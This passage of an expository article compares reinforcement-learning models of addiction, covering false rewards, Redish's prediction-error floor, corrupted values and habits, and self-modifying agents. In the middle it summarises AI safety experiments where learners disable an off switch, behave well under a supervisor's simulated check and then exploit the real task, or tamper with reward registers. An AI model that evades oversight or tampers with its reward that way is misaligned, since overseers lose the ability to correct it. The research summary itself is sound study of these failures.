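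They reason that V_seed can be at most r for every cell the snake could still fill, which is 60r on this board. Dividing by r gives

$$\frac{k-1}{\gamma} > 64 - 4 = 60$$

Behzadan and colleagues say that k = 6 and u = 8 satisfy this condition, but (6 − 1)/0.9 is about 5.6. To satisfy it, k would have to be above 55. They also require k to be smaller than u, so the drug would have to lengthen the snake by more than 55 cells. Only 60 cells are free, so one dose would nearly end the game. Behzadan, Yampolskiy and Munir published a workshop version under the same title in 2019, with the same equations, settings, results and mistake.

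The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so the drug could still be the better choice at k = 6, and a rough calculation suggests that it is. The limit of 60 counts every future seed at full weight, although the learner discounts each move by 0.9. If the snake reaches a seed every five moves, all future seeds are worth only about 1.4 seeds now. The figure of 5.6 is well above that, while k = 1.5 gives only 0.56.

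### Whether choosing the drug is a mistake

At k = 6, eating the drug is the right choice by the standard the learner was trained on. A drug followed by instant death is worth 120, while a full board of 60 seeds, eaten one every five moves starting now, is worth about 49 at a discount of 0.9.

Behzadan and colleagues define addictive behaviour as a compulsive pursuit of short-term reward that defies the aim of maximising long-term cumulative reward. They write that aim as an undiscounted sum, but they train the learner with a discount factor that reduces a reward 20 moves away to about 12% of its weight, so they judge the learner by a different quantity from the one it maximises. At a discount factor of 0.99, the 60 seeds would be worth about 388, more than a drug that ended the game. The impatient consumers in Becker and Murphy's theory, who become addicted more easily, resemble the learner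 with the lower discount factor.

The reward in Snake is not false either, because the experimenters decided that the drug should give a reward of 120, and it does. They built a large reward followed by delayed harm, and a learner that takes it is responding correctly to the rewards it receives.

The two-path example contains a mistake only because it stipulates that 0.5 of the drug's reward is false. A learner whose drug path really was worth 1.5 would make the same choices, as in the mirror worlds of the corrupted reward channel. If addiction were only this, it would look from the outside like a strong preference, and a better alternative would be enough to end it. People who say they want to stop and cannot seem to be describing something else, although a slow return to the alternative could account for some of what they report.

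### Where the false reward enters

Among the formal accounts of artificial agents, the corrupted reward channel matches this view most closely. Its corruption function would turn a true reward of 1 into 1.5 on the drug path and leave the reward on the food path unchanged. The account applies whatever the cause of the corruption, so it covers a hospital patient on morphine as well as someone who seeks the drug out.

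Everitt and colleagues classify brain electrodes and hedonic drugs as reward function tampering. In their gridworld, a single step on a settings tile has a lasting effect, but Olds's rats got at most half a second of current from each press and then had to let go and press again. The current did not make anything else in the cage more rewarding, which may be part of the reason some of the rats did so little else.

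Olds's results complicate the idea that stimulating the brain with an electrode is wireheading in Gao's sense of acting directly on the reward signal. With the electrode at some sites, rats pressed faster when they were hungry. At others, castrated rats pressed faster after an injection of testosterone. Across 16 animals, the sites where hunger raised the rate tended to be those where testosterone lowered it, and vice versa, so a general increase in activity cannot explain both effects. If the current set the final reward, neither hunger nor hormones should have changed how rewarding it was. Olds concluded that the reward system has separate parts for food, sex and other drives. On that reading, the current acts before the brain combines their signals into one number, either inside the reward function or at its inputs.

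A bonus of 0.5 in R leads to a learned value of 1.35 whether the drug falsified the reward function's inputs, changed the function or overwrote its output. All three descriptions place the drug's effect before the subtraction that produces δ. If dopamine carries δ, cocaine is hard to fit into that position because it acts after the subtraction.

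## The view that a drug is a false prediction error

Cocaine raises dopamine no matter how well the learner predicted the dose, so Redish's 2004 model adds the drug's effect directly to the prediction error, δ. Redish did not claim that extra dopamine is the only effect of addictive drugs, or the only reason people become addicted to them.

### Redish's equation

In Redish's model, a learner spends a time d in state s, then enters state s′ and receives the reward there. Its error is

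$$\delta = \max\big\{\,\gamma^{d}\,[R(s') + V(s')] - V(s) + D(s'),\;\; D(s')\,\big\}$$

D(s′) is the drug term, a surge of dopamine on entering the drug state. The expression before the comma is the ordinary error plus this surge. The max takes the larger of that sum and D(s′), so the error is never smaller than D(s′).

Each dose raises the value of the state before the drug by at least αD, however high that value already is, so the value grows without limit. The growth also spreads back to earlier states. Redish therefore calls the drug term noncompensable. He predicted from this that an animal would still learn about an added cue even when it fully expected the drug, and that in experienced animals dopamine would surge at both the cue and the drug.

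When D is 0, the equation as printed reduces to the larger of the ordinary error and zero, so an ordinary reward could never produce a negative error, even if it was smaller than expected. *Reward prediction-errors weighted by cue salience produces addictive behaviors in simulations* (Kalhan, Garrido and colleagues, 2023), which Redish co-wrote, points this out and corrects the rule by applying the floor only when there is a drug. The two-path example uses the corrected rule.

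### Choices and costs in the simulations

Redish simulated a learner that chose repeatedly between two paths. One led to a drug with a reward of 1.0 and a drug term of 0.025. The other led to an ordinary reward, which he varied from 0 to about 3. The learner was more likely to choose a path when its value was higher. It took the drug less often when the other reward was larger, but turning it away from the drug required a larger alternative later in learning (actions 750 to 1,000) than earlier (actions 250 to 500).

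The drug term here is only a fortieth of the reward, yet in Redish's account it slowly turns early use into compulsive use. The model therefore works without any strengthening or weakening of the drug's effect on dopamine over time, although Redish notes that letting D vary with experience would add such changes. It also implies that vouchers for abstaining should work best early on, before the drug's value has grown far beyond theirs.

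He then added a cost to each choice and counted how many choices the learner made in a session of fixed length. Each 0.1 increase in cost reduced the number of choices by about 15% of its zero-cost level for natural rewards (a slope of −1.5) and by about 8% for the drug (a slope of −0.8).

These slopes describe simulated learners. The gap between them widens with experience, because the cost stays constant while the drug's value grows.

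### His doubt about unlimited growth

Redish thought it "highly unlikely" that real values grow forever, because the brain has compensating mechanisms that probably limit cocaine's effect on it. He suggested multiplying every reward and every drug term by a factor that shrinks with each dose, and tried 0.99 to the power n, where n is the number of doses so far. The values then stayed finite, and he reports that the simulations otherwise behaved much as before.

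The two-path example suggests why so little changed. With this factor, the value of the drug path levels off at just over 0.9, but the factor applies to every reward, so it also shrinks the reward from food. After 100 doses it is about 0.37, and a food reward of 1 is worth only about 0.33 to the learner once its estimate has caught up. The drug path is still worth about 0.83, because the floor prevents its value from falling. The fix therefore limits the values without limiting the preference for the drug. Food would need a reward of about 2.5 to compete, compared with about 1.2 at the same point without the fix.

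### Adding to the error, putting a floor under it, and multiplying it

Redish's equation does two things to the error at once, and other models do a third. Their effects on the learner are very different.

Without the floor, adding D is the same as paying a slightly larger reward. For a single time step,

$$\gamma\,[R + V(s')] - V(s) + D \;=\; \gamma\,\Big[\Big(R + \frac{D}{\gamma}\Big) + V(s')\Big] - V(s)$$

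The right-hand side is the ordinary error of a learner whose reward is R + D/γ. A learner with the drug term and a learner with this larger reward have the same error at every step, so they store the same values and make the same choices, and behaviour alone can't distinguish them. In the two-path example, a D of 0.025 is equivalent to an extra reward of about 0.028. The value of the drug path settles at 0.925, and the learner returns to the food path if the food reward is above about 1.03.

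With the floor, the learner follows the same course until the value passes 0.90, which takes 35 visits. From then on the ordinary error is negative, so the floor applies and each visit adds 0.1 × 0.025 = 0.0025 to the value. The table compares this learner with an ordinary one and with one whose errors the drug doubles.

| Visits to the drug path | Ordinary learner | D added, no floor | D added, with floor | Error doubled |
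|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.586 | 0.602 | 0.602 | 0.803 |
| 35 | 0.877 | 0.902 | 0.902 | 0.900 |
| 135 | 0.900 | 0.925 | 1.152 | 0.900 |
| 1,035 | 0.900 | 0.925 | 3.402 | 0.900 |

After 1,035 visits, the learner prefers food to the drug only if the food reward is above about 3.8. The false bonus of 0.5 in the previous section was 18 times as large as the reward equivalent of this drug term, yet the floored learner overtakes it after about 215 visits. Unlike the false bonus, the floor puts no limit on the possible harm, since the learner would eventually turn down food worth 3.7 for a drug worth 1.

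The floor also prevents the learner from learning that the drug is bad for it. Suppose each dose makes the learner ill, which subtracts 5 from the reward. With a stored value of 3.4, the ordinary error would be about −7, which would normally lower the value sharply. The floor replaces it with +0.025. Even a learner that was ill from the first dose would raise its estimate by 0.0025 a visit, and after about 360 visits it would rate the drug path above food. This would take thousands of trials, because until then the learner would take the drug path only when exploring.

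One could still describe the floored learner as receiving a false reward, but that reward would have to rise with the learner's own value estimate. When the stored value is 3.4, the reward would have to be about 3.8, and slightly more on the next visit. An ordinary reward function depends on what happens in the world, not on the learner's expectations.

Multiplying the error is much less harmful in this example. Doubling δ has the same effect as doubling the learning rate α, so the learner reaches 0.9 sooner. As long as the rewards are fixed, it still settles there, because the error is zero at that value and doubling it changes nothing.

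The value the learner settles on can move when rewards vary and the drug enlarges positive errors more than negative ones. Suppose a path gives a reward of 0 or 2 with equal probability, and the learner triples only its positive errors. The average reward is 1, so the discounted value should settle around 0.9. Instead it hovers around 1.35, where a tripled gain of 0.45 balances a loss of 1.35. The false bonus of 0.5 produced the same value.

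Kalhan and colleagues use a multiplier of this kind, which they call salience. The learner changes its value by αδκ, where

$$\kappa = 1 + \log\big[(\delta + \bar\delta)^2 + 1\big] + \text{a term that shrinks as the reward gets further away}$$

and δ̄ is the learner's average prediction error. If the average error is 0.5, an error of +0.5 makes the middle term about 0.69 (using natural logarithms), while an error of −0.5 makes it 0. So a learner used to good surprises gives further good surprises more weight than disappointments. Their model also keeps Redish's drug term and floor for drugs, so salience changes how fast the drug's value climbs, and the floor is still what keeps it climbing.

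They contrast their model with an earlier one by Zhang and colleagues (2009), in which salience multiplies the reward itself, so a reward of 5 with a salience of 2 has the same effect as a reward of 10. The earlier model belongs with the false-reward accounts, even though it grew out of a theory about dopamine and motivation.

### Why the reward-tampering diagrams leave the error out

Everitt and colleagues' diagrams have nodes for states, actions, observations, rewards and the parameters of the reward function. Some versions add the user's feedback, the agent's beliefs and the model it uses to predict events. None has a node for the prediction error or a stored value.

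The reason is that their standard agent uses a model of what will happen to work out the expected total reward of every possible policy, then follows the best one. It calculates these values on the spot and doesn't correct them by trial and error. On the two paths, such an agent would find that food and the drug both give a reward of 1 and would have no preference. If food gave 1.2, it would choose food every time, however often it had taken the drug.

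Adding a node for the error wouldn't be enough, because the arrows in these diagrams can't show that an agent learns the wrong value from correct information. An arrow into an action shows what information the agent has when it acts, and the agent is assumed to make the best use of that information. Redish's learner receives the true reward of every dose, but its update rule turns that information into the wrong value.

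Everitt and colleagues chose this level of description deliberately, because they are looking for instrumental goals, whatever process might lead an agent to pursue them. They say these goals matter mainly for agents capable enough to act on them. They also allow the state to be as large as the whole universe. The state would then include a learner's stored values, and a reward function could use them to reproduce Redish's floor. It would be a strange reward function, because the learner's rising expectations would increase its output.

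### Learners whose actions go wrong

Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, come closer, because their results depend on the learning rule. They study learners whose chosen action is not always the one that happens. A supervisor might override it, or the learner might have damaged its own machinery. They add one function to the usual decision process:

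$$\mathcal{P}_A(a \mid \pi, s)$$

This is the probability that action a takes place in state s when the learner's policy is π. Without interference, it equals the policy's own probability for a.

In one of their tests, the drug is whisky. The learner can walk over a bottle of it on the way to its goal in a small grid. Drinking gives a small reward, but afterwards the learner's moves have a high chance of being random. In another grid, a supervisor may stop the learner unless the learner first disables its off switch. In a third test, the learner can do a task in simulation or in reality, and can either complete it honestly or exploit a flaw in the reward. Completing it honestly gives a reward of 0 in simulation and 2 in reality, while exploiting the flaw gives 1 in simulation and 3 in reality. Before letting the learner act in reality, a supervisor simulates its policy and aborts the task,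 with a reward of −3, if the policy would exploit the simulation.

| Learning algorithm | Drinks the whisky | Disables the off switch | Behaviour under the simulated check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Yes | No | Tries to exploit the real task, and the supervisor stops it |
| Virtual Sarsa | Yes | No | Same as Q-learning |
| Empirical Sarsa | No | Yes | Exploits the simulation |
| Evolution strategies | No | Yes | Behaves in simulation, then exploits the real task |

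The algorithms differ in how they estimate future reward. Q-learning updates as if it will take the best available action in the next state, even if interference will make it do something else. Virtual Sarsa uses the action its policy picks, and empirical Sarsa uses the action that is actually carried out. Evolution strategies ignore individual steps and keep policies that earn more total reward. Langlois and Everitt prove that Q-learning and virtual Sarsa converge to the policy that would be best if nobody interfered with their actions.

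In the third test, a learner looks compulsive without a drug. The Q-learning agent kept choosing the real task and trying to exploit it, although the supervisor stopped it and it received a reward of −3. It credited the −3 to aborting, the action that took place, so its value for exploiting stayed high. Redish's learner also fails to learn from bad outcomes, but its chosen actions are carried out, and it fails because the correction is the wrong size.

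Their convergence proof applies to only one of the two problems. It covers any learner that adds a reward with a fixed average to the discounted value of some next action, provided a consistent set of values exists. Adding D without the floor fits this description, since it only makes the reward larger. With the floor, no finite value for the drug path is consistent with the rule, so the proof doesn't apply.

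### Feedback stored in blocks

The other close relative is *REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020), an experimental platform in which an agent collects apples in a simulated three-dimensional world. The agent's feedback is stored in registers made of physical objects in that world. A typical register is a pair of blocks, and the agent reads the distance between them along one axis as a number, which it can change by pushing a block. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (2020) explains that moving one of the blocks corrupts the feedback for the next step, while moving the other corrupts it at every later step.

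Kumar and colleagues describe the behaviour of three kinds of agent. An agent that learned from the reward in the register went straight to the blocks and carried them about, ignoring the apples. An agent that imitated demonstrations collected apples and left the blocks alone. A third agent received "value advice", a score for how good each action was in the long run, and chose the highest-scoring action at each step. It collected apples as intended until it came close enough to a register to change the score immediately, and then picked up the register.

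The value-advice agent is the closest of the three to the addiction models, because the number it corrupts is an estimate of long-run value. But the corruption still comes from outside the agent, through blocks it can push. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that agents on their platform cannot manipulate their own source code or internal activations, so the platform cannot represent a drug that acts on the learning calculation. Botworld, an earlier system by Soares and Fallenstein (2014), stores the agent's own program in registers as well, so it could in principle represent a corrupted error, although they did not design it for modern learning algorithms.

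Kumar and colleagues also argue, much like the algebra above, that tampering with the function that computes feedback is no different from corrupting its output at every step, if the agent observes the same feedback. An added error presented as a reward meets this condition, but the floored error meets it only if the false output also tracks the learner's expectations.

### A floor in policy-gradient training

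Many artificial learners, including language models trained to reason, use policy-gradient methods, which adjust the probabilities of actions directly. The size of the adjustment depends on the advantage, which is the outcome minus a baseline. A positive advantage makes the action more likely and a negative one less likely, so the advantage has the same role as δ. The effect of a floor would depend on where the baseline comes from.

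Suppose a learner chooses between food worth 1 and a drug worth 0.5, and the baseline is the true average of its rewards. Ordinarily the drug has a negative advantage and the learner gives it up. With a floor of 0.025 on the drug's advantage, the drug becomes slightly more likely each time the learner takes it. Taking food also makes food more likely, and the two effects balance when food's advantage is also 0.025. This happens when the learner takes the drug on 5% of trials, so the floor does only limited damage.

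In actor–critic methods the baseline is a stored value trained by the same error as the policy. If that error has the floor, every dose raises the baseline, and only food can lower it. For a learner that takes each path half the time, the baseline settles at 1.025, assuming it adjusts much faster than the policy. Food then has an advantage of −0.025 and the drug +0.025, so the learner shifts towards the drug. As it eats less often, the baseline climbs further, to about 1.2 when 90% of its choices are drugs, and food's advantage falls further. The learner ends up choosing only the drug. This would also happen with food worth 100, where the baseline would settle at 100.025 for a learner that takes each path half the time.

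The choice of baseline can also leave a learner committed to the worse action. In *Beyond variance reduction*, Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020) trained a learner on two actions worth 1 and 0, with the baseline fixed at −1. Both advantages were positive, so the learner reinforced whatever it did. In 5%, 14% and 22% of runs, depending on the step size, it ended up committed to the action worth 0. They also prove that it can stay committed to that action for ever. A floor above zero on every action's prediction error would create the same condition.

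A floor at exactly zero is milder, because a bad action gets no reinforcement and becomes less likely whenever the learner reinforces a better one. *ReLU to the Rescue* (2023) deliberately uses such a floor in an actor–critic method that learns only from positive advantages.

Engineers sometimes have good reason to limit negative advantages. In GRPO, a common method for training language models, an answer's advantage is its score compared with the scores of other answers to the same question, so the baseline comes from actual scores and no stored value can inflate it. *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?* (2026) studies GRPO training on old answers with loose limits on each update. The model repeatedly lowered the probability of low-scoring answers, and this over-suppression came before training collapsed.

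Removing the negative side might still leave the model with too narrow a range of answers. Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics and found that positive advantages were the main reason its probabilities concentrated on a few options. But Park, Kim and colleagues (2025) report, in *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning*, that restricting negative updates spreads the probabilities out. Both teams changed the limits on how far an update could move a probability, which is less drastic than imposing a floor. Park and colleagues add that the direction of the effect depends on the shape of a pretrained language model's probabilities, so it may not carry over to other learners.

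## The view that a drug corrupts stored values or habits

Drug seeking often continues when there is no drug in the body. Nothing is then inflating the reward or adding to the prediction error, so the learner can only act on what it has already stored. This is the best argument that the drug corrupts stored values or habits. The drug may have left behind a value that is too high, or a habit that a familiar place triggers whether or not the drug is there or the user still wants it.

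*Silencing the critics* (Takahashi, Schoenbaum and Niv, 2008) collects several animal studies that support this view. Rats that had received cocaine failed to use information about expected outcomes to guide their behaviour, and amphetamine had a similar effect in another task. In a further study, researchers exposed animals to drug cues while infusing the amygdala, a region involved in emotional learning, with substances that disrupt how the brain stores a memory again after recalling it. This reduced the relapse that such cues trigger, so the stored memories were probably part of its cause.

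The false-reward and false-error accounts also lead to wrong stored values. In the two-path example, the floor in Redish's model had raised the drug path's value to 3.4 after 1,035 visits. The view in this section differs from them only if the stored values or habits are wrong while the rewards and errors are right.

### One error, two stores

An actor–critic learner stores its policy as a propensity, p, for each action in each state, which is a score for how strongly it leans towards that action. The prediction error that corrects the critic's values also changes these propensities:

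$$V(s) \leftarrow V(s) + \alpha\,\delta \qquad\qquad p(s,a) \leftarrow p(s,a) + \alpha\,\delta$$

The actor never sees the reward itself, only the error.

A drug could therefore corrupt either the critic's stored values or the actor's stored habits. A learner with a corrupted critic expects too much from the drug and is disappointed each time. A learner with a corrupted actor may know what the drug is worth and take it anyway, which is closer to what people describe when they say they want to stop and can't. The theory of incentive salience, which Zhang and colleagues modelled in 2009, offers a third possibility, that the drug changes how strongly the brain responds when it reads out a stored value.

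### A corrupted value washes out

Suppose something sets the drug path's stored value to 3.4 once, and every later prediction error is computed correctly. The drug still gives a reward of 1, so the first visit produces an error of 0.9 − 3.4 = −2.5 and the value falls to 3.15.

| Visits since the corruption | Stored value of the drug path | Error on the next visit | Food reward needed to compete |
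|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.4 | −2.5 | 3.78 |
| 10 | 1.772 | −0.872 | 1.97 |
| 20 | 1.204 | −0.304 | 1.34 |
| 50 | 0.913 | −0.013 | 1.01 |

After 50 visits the corruption is almost gone. If the path stops giving any reward, its value falls faster and is below the food path's 0.9 after 13 visits. This pattern fits one of the studies that Takahashi and colleagues cite, in which cocaine made rats' actions insensitive to outcomes but not to extinction, the loss of a response that no longer brings a reward.

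However, the value falls only when the learner returns to the drug path. After a year away, the learner still has a stored value of 3.4 and will head for the drug at the first opportunity. A single corruption can therefore explain relapse after abstinence, but not years of continued use, because every dose corrects the learner's estimate of the drug's value.

One way to rescue the view is to assume that each dose corrupts the stored value again. If every dose raises the value by 0.045 on top of ordinary learning, the value settles at 1.35, the same value that the false bonus of 0.5 produced, and the two learners then behave identically. This fixed increase has the same effect as Redish's drug term without the floor, so repeated corruption of this kind amounts to a false reward. The view is distinct from the false-reward account only if the stored value has stopped updating through learning.

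### Why the offset cancels

The washing-out result follows from a more general one about reward shaping, the practice of paying a learner extra rewards to guide it towards a goal. Badly chosen extra rewards can teach it the wrong behaviour. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed that the best policy stays the same if the extra reward for moving from s to s′ has the form

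$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where Φ, the potential, is any fixed score for each state. They also proved that, apart from rescaling the rewards, no other kind of addition is safe in every task.

Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, then proved that a learner whose starting values are too high by Φ makes the same updates as a learner with correct starting values that receives F as extra reward. In the example, Φ is 2.5 on the drug path and 0 elsewhere. Stepping onto the path adds 0.9 × 2.5 = 2.25 to the reward, and finishing it subtracts 2.5. The subtraction comes one step later, so at the fork it is discounted to 0.9 × 2.5 = 2.25 and cancels the gain exactly.

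The false bonus of 0.5 does not have this form, because the learner never pays it back. Redish's floor also prevents repayment.

Wiewiora's proof requires the offset to be the same for every action available in a state. A drug that raised the score of only one action, such as turning towards the drug at the fork, would break this condition and change the learner's choices immediately. Wiewiora and colleagues extended shaping to potentials that also depend on actions in *Principled Methods for Advising Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2003). Ordinary learning can still correct an offset that differs between actions, but the speed of correction depends on which store holds the error.

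### A corrupted habit lasts longer

A corrupted critic also distorts the actor's propensities. Suppose that an actor–critic learner has settled values, with 0.81 at the fork, when the drug path's value jumps to 3.4. The next step onto the drug path gives an error of 0.9 × 3.4 − 0.81 = 2.25, which raises the actor's propensity for that step. As the critic recovers, later errors reverse most of this increase. But while the fork's value is too high, stepping towards food gives a negative error, which lowers the propensity for food. If the learner takes the food path on every tenth trip, its propensity ends up about 0.22 higher for the drug and 0.22 lower for food. Every error is then zero as long as the two paths are equally good, so the gap remains.

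A drug that changed the actor directly could do more lasting damage. Suppose the critic is accurate, but the actor's propensity for the drug step is 5 points higher than for the food step, and each point multiplies the odds of choosing the drug by about 2.7, as in a common choice rule. The learner then takes the food path about once in 150 trips. If the food reward rose to 1.2, a learner whose only fault was a stored drug value of 3.4, and which had the correct value for the new food, would switch after 25 doses, because each dose lowers the stored value. The learner with the corrupted actor gets almost no error from a dose, because its critic already predicts the drug's value accurately. It learns only from the rare food trips, each of which closes the gap by about 0.03, so it would need roughly 5,000 trips to become indifferent between the two paths.

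### Cocaine and the two parts of the striatum

One proposed mapping puts the critic's values in the ventral (lower) part of the striatum and the actor in the dorsolateral (upper, outer) part. Studies of prolonged drug use fit a shift from the ventral to the dorsolateral part. *Imbalanced Decision Hierarchy in Addicts Emerging from Drug-Hijacked Dopamine Spiraling Circuit* describes a study by Willuhn and colleagues in which rats took cocaine for three weeks. Drug cues triggered dopamine release in the ventral striatum after very little training, but in the dorsolateral striatum only after extensive training. *A neuronal activation correlate in striatum and prefrontal cortex* compared rats that worked for cocaine with rats that worked for sucrose. The cocaine group had higher levels of a marker of neuronal activity in both parts of the striatum after 10 days, but only in the dorsal part after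 60 days.

Takahashi, Roesch and colleagues (2007) recorded from single neurons in both areas. Some of their rats had received cocaine one to three months earlier, and the others had received saline. The rats learned to respond to an odour that predicted sucrose and to hold back from one that predicted bitter quinine. The experimenters then swapped which odour predicted which liquid.

In the saline rats, ventral neurons began to distinguish the odours before the rats responded accurately, as a critic's values should. Dorsolateral neurons distinguished them later, as the rats' responses became accurate. In the cocaine rats, the ventral population never distinguished the odours, while slightly more dorsolateral neurons than usual responded to them. These rats learned the first version of the task normally but completed far fewer reversals.

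Takahashi, Schoenbaum and Niv offer two explanations. In the first, the critic assigns the same value to every state. The two value terms in their error equation then cancel, and only the immediate reward is left:

$$\delta = r + V(s') - V(s) = r$$

In the two-path example, if the critic is stuck at 0, the actor receives an error of 0 at the fork whichever way it turns, so it never learns which path to prefer. On arrival the error is 0.9 every time, because no prediction builds up to cancel the reward. The actor can therefore still learn simple tasks with immediate rewards, such as the odour task, and may learn them faster. But the reinforcement never fades, so the habit becomes very strong and hard to reverse.

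In the second explanation, cocaine damages the dopamine error, which would disrupt both stores. The rats' normal learning of the first task counts against this unless some other system can train the actor. Takahashi and colleagues think the wider evidence suggests that cocaine interferes with the critic and leaves the error signal partly working. Drug-exposed animals and people are unusually sensitive to delay and to the size of a reward, as a learner trained mainly on immediate reward would be. The recordings are inconclusive, and Takahashi and colleagues acknowledge that a complete loss of values is an unrealistic extreme. *Separate neural substrates for skill learning and performance in the ventral* (2007) found that rats needed the dorsal striatum to perform a skill but not to learn it, which does not fit an actor that learns there from the critic's errors.

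A stuck critic would make food reinforcement persistent too, so this account explains rigid and impulsive behaviour better than it explains a preference for drugs. Under this account, drugs have an advantage mainly because their benefits come quickly and much of the harm comes later. Findings from the amygdala give more specific evidence about stored values. After cocaine exposure, neurons there kept encoding the odours' original meanings even when those meanings had been reversed, and removing the region restored normal reversal learning. The old association seems to have remained intact and interfered with new learning, as one would expect of stored values that have stopped updating.

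### A teaching signal without reward

Habits may also have their own teaching signal. Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues (2025), in *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal*, trained mice to poke their noses into a central port, listen to a burst of tones, and go left or right depending on whether the tones were mostly low or mostly high. A correct choice earned a drop of water. A fluorescent sensor measured dopamine in the ventral striatum and in the tail of the striatum, its rear part.

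Ventral dopamine resembled a reward prediction error. Dopamine in the tail rose when the mouse turned towards the side opposite the recording site, and hardly responded to the reward. The response shrank as the mice learned. It was smaller when a mouse had made the same choice to the same sound the time before, and it grew again when white noise replaced a familiar sound. An unexpectedly large or small reward made no significant difference. Greenstreet and colleagues conclude that the signal is an action prediction error:

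$$\delta_a = a - A(s) \qquad\qquad A(s) \leftarrow A(s) + \varepsilon\,\delta_a$$

Here a is the action taken, A(s) is how strongly the learner expects to take each action in state s, and ε is a learning rate. The equation has no reward term.

They then triggered dopamine release in the tail, on one side of the brain, as mice made a choice. Over a session, the mice became biased towards the choice paired with stimulation, although the stimulation did not affect the choice on the trial in which it occurred. Stimulation when the outcome arrived did not produce this bias, and the mice did not seek out places where they received stimulation. So the signal appears to strengthen an action without making anything more rewarding.

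In their simulations, a controller trained only by this signal could not learn the task, because it repeated its random choices. When combined with an actor–critic learner, the controller sped up learning and took over the choices as the actor's propensities decayed. The mice showed a similar shift, in that inhibiting neurons in the tail of the striatum began to affect their choices consistently only once the mice were choosing correctly more than 65% of the time.

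The mice worked for water, so applying this to drugs is an inference. A learner that turns towards the drug often enough, for whatever reason, would build up a strong expectation of doing so. At the learning rate in most of the simulations, 0.01, the expectation would reach 0.99 after 500 trips. Making the drug worthless would not reduce the expectation, since the equation doesn't include reward. In the simulated version, errors below zero count as zero, so choosing food strengthens a rival habit but never weakens the old one. A drug that raised dopamine in the tail might speed up the learning by exaggerating the action error, but the habit would form without that effect. It is hard to call the habit corrupt, because it accurately records what the learner has done.

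Dopamine may also help store links between events that have no value. In *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains*, Costa, Shimbo and colleagues (2025) found that dopamine release in rats tracked errors in predicting neutral cues as well as rewards.

### Agents that modify themselves

The formal counterpart of a corrupted store is an agent that changes its own policy or goals. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, let each action have two parts, a move in the world and a choice of the policy or utility function for the next step. A utility function scores histories of events and has the role that reward has for a learner. They compare three agents:

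- A hedonistic agent scores future events by whatever utility function it will have then.
- An ignorant agent uses its present utility function and assumes that its present policy will go on making the choices.
- A realistic agent uses its present utility function but predicts the choices its modified policy will make.

Suppose food is worth 0.5 at every step. A dose is worth 0.6 once, but afterwards the agent's policy always picks something worth 0.2. With a discount factor of 0.9, always choosing food is worth 5.

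| Agent | Value of taking the dose | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Ignorant | 0.6 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.1 | Dose |
| Realistic | 0.6 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.4 | Food |

The ignorant agent takes the dose for its reward and changes its policy by accident, much as the stored-habit view describes a first-time user. Becker and Murphy's forward-looking consumers are closer to the realistic agent. The hedonistic agent would want the dose only if it also changed the utility function, and would value the dose at 10 if the change made every event count as 1, the maximum. Everitt and colleagues prove that a hedonistic agent always does best by its own measure if it rewrites its utility function this way, and that a realistic agent makes only modifications that are harmless as judged by its original utility function. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) gives an earlier result like the one for realistic agents, but for agents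 that modify themselves only when they expect a strict gain.

The match is imperfect, partly because Everitt and colleagues define a policy as a rule that maps the agent's whole history to its next action. A learner that updates its values by Q-learning or Sarsa therefore still follows a single policy, and a drug habit that builds up through the normal learning rule is not a self-modification. Damage from outside the learning rule is a self-modification, and one of their examples is a Mars rover that drives into a rock and damages its computer. If cocaine disables the critic, that is also a self-modification. They treat wireheading as a separate problem, in which the agent subverts the reward or evidence that reaches it from outside.

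Their agents also keep a modified policy until that policy selects another. A learner whose stored value jumps to 3.4 also has a new policy by their definition, but that policy still includes the learning rule, which nearly undoes the change over 50 visits to the drug path.

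## The view that a drug corrupts the agent's reading of its situation

A learner attaches values to states, so it must identify its current state before it can use them. If it misidentifies the state, it will use the value of a different situation and choose badly, even if the reward, the prediction error and every stored value are correct. Further experience may not help, because the learner will attribute the new evidence to the same wrong state.

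The best argument for suspecting the state representation is that a learner could misread its situation without containing a wrong number. An inflated reward, an added prediction error or a corrupted stored value each leaves a wrong number somewhere in the learner, which an experimenter could in principle find.

### Losses filed under another situation

Redish, Jensen, Johnson and Kurth-Nelson proposed an account of this kind in *Reconciling reinforcement learning models with behavioral extinction and renewal* (2007). They started from a problem with extinction in temporal-difference models, where a learner that stops getting a reward unlearns the value that predicted it. But animals that have stopped responding often start again very quickly, an effect called renewal, and they could not do this if they had lost the old value.

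In the two-path example, suppose the drug path's value has settled at 0.9 and the path then gives no reward for 20 visits, perhaps because the learner is in a clinic. If those visits update the old value, it falls to about 0.11, and after the drug returns the learner needs another 20 visits to bring it back to 0.8. If the learner instead treats the clinic as a new situation with its own value, the old value stays at 0.9, and on the first day home the learner prefers the drug as much as before.

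A learner like this may have nothing wrong with it. If the drug is available at home but not in the clinic, the learner is right to keep a separate value for each place, and its predictions are accurate in both. The state representation is at fault only if its categories don't match the world.

Gambling is a case where the learner misreads its situation. Redish (2021), in *Addiction from a Computational Perspective*, explains that the 2007 model joins a temporal-difference learner to a process, borrowed from models of perception, that sorts cues into situations. Wins taught the simulated learner a higher value, while losses made it recategorise the situation. In an extreme example, a slot machine costs 1 per play and pays out 8 one time in ten, so a play gains 7 or loses 1, and on average loses 0.2. A learner with a single state for the machine would settle on a value near −0.18 and stop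 playing. Another learner credits each win to "the machine when it is lucky" and decides after each loss that the machine was not lucky that time. After 100 plays with ten wins, it has lost 20 overall, but its value for the lucky machine is 4.1 and rising towards 6.3, so it expects to win the next time it plays.

Each error in this example is correct for the state that the learner assigns it to. The gambler, unlike the learner with Redish's floor, computes the negative error in full but assigns it to a different state.

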